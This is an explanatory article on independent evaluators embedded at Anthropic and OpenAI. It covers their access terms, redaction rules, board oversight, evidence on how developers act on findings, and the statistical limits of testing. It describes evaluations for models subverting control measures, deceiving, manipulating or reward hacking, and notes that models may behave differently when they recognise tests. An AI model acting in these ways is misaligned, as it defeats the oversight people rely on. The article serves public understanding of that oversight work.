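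*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them.

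Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

These terms are narrower than those for METR's November assessment of AI-assisted research, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. But they still protect details of model design, so Anthropic might be able to withhold some of the kinds of evidence it removed then. METR's reports as an embedded evaluator will show how much difference the narrower categories make.

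Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR can afford to meet that condition, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it still depends on Anthropic for access, which it could lose by publishing a report the company considers unfair.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI signed its first agreements two months later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

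Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them, or their successors, under control. The team is to assess four claims:

- training did not reward subversion;
- demanding tests do not provoke it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

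METR's first assessment concerns OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating). A good score on a poor test is weak evidence that a model is safe, so checking the tests may be more useful than running them again.

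Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work can be just as valuable for safety, but advising a company serves a different purpose from reporting to the public.

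The table compares the terms of three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Tools similar to those of the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and records, and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
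| Conversations with staff | Encouraged by the company | Substantive talks with pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told about others first | No provision in the published terms |
| Possible redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Staff statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |

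Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused in the final report.

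The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and embedded evaluation is supposed to reveal risks that arise before release, but the public will see results only for models that OpenAI has already released.

Transluce's pilot is as short as a level 1 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale but has some level 2 access, such as transcripts from training and the company's written safety arguments. METR's role at Anthropic appears closer to level 2 overall. Neither approaches level 3, where auditors could examine any decision they chose. The published terms do not provide for surprise visits or for a second team to repeat a random sample of the work.

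### When an employee tells an assessor something

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule may catch errors, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an assessor who has been at the company for a few weeks may misunderstand. But when OpenAI confirms a statement, the public receives the company's attestation rather than the independent evidence the assessor was there to provide.

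The rule on pre-approved staff could matter more. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if other employees approach Apollo's team, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Those employees can't easily use this route to report a fault without a manager finding out, although they may have other channels, such as the anonymous one that SB 53 requires. By contrast, aviation regulators had to remove names and limit punishment before many staff would report their errors.

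This also makes it harder to learn whether the gaps between self-assessment and practice are smaller at companies where staff can speak safely. Embedded assessors could compare what employees say in private with what the company publishes, but only if employees will talk to them.

### Do the agreements meet Altman's pledge?

Critics say that the assessors don't have employee-level access, and Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to the employee-level or employee-like kind. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to staff shows assessors what they have missed, and that documents selected by the company can't easily replace those conversations.

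Apollo has criticised the terms too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the pilot fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result.

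If Apollo examined one part of one model's training and reported no sign that it rewarded subversion, OpenAI could truthfully say that outside assessors had found no problem. Many readers would wrongly assume this applied to the company's models in general.

OpenAI responds that it has given deep access where it matters. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors could use some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

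OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

Both judgements are fair. An employee can generally talk to colleagues without prior approval, so the terms fall short of what "employee-like" ordinarily means. But they let outsiders examine training runs and monitoring records that they could not have seen a year earlier. The dispute resembles those over safety frameworks, where a developer made a loosely worded promise and then interpreted it itself. Anthropic also called METR's access "employee-like", and its published terms come much closer to that description.

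### Who has to act on a finding

Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee, which sits above the company's management, will also receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything redacted from the public version.

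That body's independence depends partly on its members. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) says that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. The site exists to criticise OpenAI, but the overlap is a matter of record. Directors with duties to both organisations may hesitate to delay a profitable model. The published terms also don't require the committee to act on a finding or to explain publicly why it didn't.

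There is some evidence on how developers have responded to outside findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations released between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The study identified 211 of these as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

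For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86%). They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

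The 86% can include problems that companies fixed without acknowledging the finding, so it may overstate the share they ignored. For example, if an outside group shows that a model gives dangerous answers to a certain kind of prompt, the developer might train the next version to refuse and mention only "improved safety" in its release notes. The study would count that finding as unanswered even if the fix worked perfectly. If companies had fixed half of the 154 in this way, the share without any response would be 77 of 179, or 43%.

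Companies may have good reasons not to announce a fix. A detailed account could help attackers find similar weaknesses, and some findings may be wrong or concern a model that is about to be withdrawn. An announced fix may also fail, so the 25 documented responses did not necessarily solve the problems they addressed.

The Belfer Center concludes only that there is little public evidence that developers respond consistently to evaluators' findings. This is still a problem for anyone who relies on outside evaluation. A hospital inspector can return to see whether staff have corrected a fault, but an evaluator who reports a weakness to an AI developer and hears nothing back may have to find out independently whether it still exists, perhaps without access to the version that had it. The researchers recommend formal rules for responding to findings, fixing problems and following up, based on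 oversight in fields such as food, medicines and transport. The study's first author, Stephen Casper, also contributed to Brundage and colleagues' auditing proposal, so the two aren't entirely independent arguments for stronger oversight.

### Can assessors be given enough access without exposing secrets?

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* describes a practical tension between the access evaluators need and developers' need to protect secrets, such as their models and training methods. Evaluators also need privacy, because a developer that saw the questions in an outside test could train its model to answer them.

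Each extra assessor also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key it used to access public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, a future attack could do more damage.

Financial auditors routinely handle confidential records, and their methods can also work for audits of AI developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it for the others. This addresses the objection to giving assessors access, but the public still can't see the evidence. Readers of a heavily redacted report have to trust the assessor instead of the developer. That is an improvement only if they have better reasons to trust the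 assessor, so it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the assessor.

### Too few assessors and too few standards

The same few organisations appear in almost every arrangement. METR works inside both leading developers and has also assessed Google and Meta. A flaw in one of its methods could affect verdicts on all four companies, and there may be nobody else with similar access to notice it. The shortage of assessors also weakens their independence, because they and developers' staff come from the same small community and may hope to work for each other one day. OpenAI's protocols include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. More funding alone won't quickly solve the shortage, because the work requires people who could earn high salaries at the developers.

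Transluce will report the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. This will help readers compare assessments, but it doesn't establish how safe a model has to be. Without a standard for that, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own rules but has no agreed basis for calling those rules inadequate. OpenAI is right that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, but that is as much a reason to start with generous access as to start with little. Assessors who can see more will learn sooner what a standard should require.

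### What testing can't establish

A more basic objection is that no amount of testing can show that a model is safe. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on an online forum, argues that evaluation organisations have reversed the burden of proof by letting companies carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, when companies ought to show that it is safe. It notes that the UK's AI Security Institute says its own evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety.

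The statistical part of this objection is sound. Suppose testers try a model 3,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The tests therefore can't confidently rule out a failure rate just under 0.1%. At that rate, a model that handles a million similar tasks a day would fail almost 1,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and a model that recognises tests may not.

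The objection applies less to claims about what a company does. An assessor with access to the right systems can establish whether a filter runs on a particular platform, whether a test environment is connected to the internet, or whether staff followed the release procedure. Several of the worst errors disclosed in 2026 involved facts like these, which an assessor can check without knowing how to prove a model safe.

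A regulator could also put the burden of proof on the developer rather than the public, by requiring a complete argument for safety before the developer trains or releases a model. Independent assessors would then judge whether the evidence supports that argument. Much of METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports already takes this form. But when METR found in May 2026 that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion about automated research, nothing required the company to stop using or selling the model. The forum post's criticism is strongest here, because an assessor who finds a company's evidence inadequate can only publish the finding and hope somebody acts.
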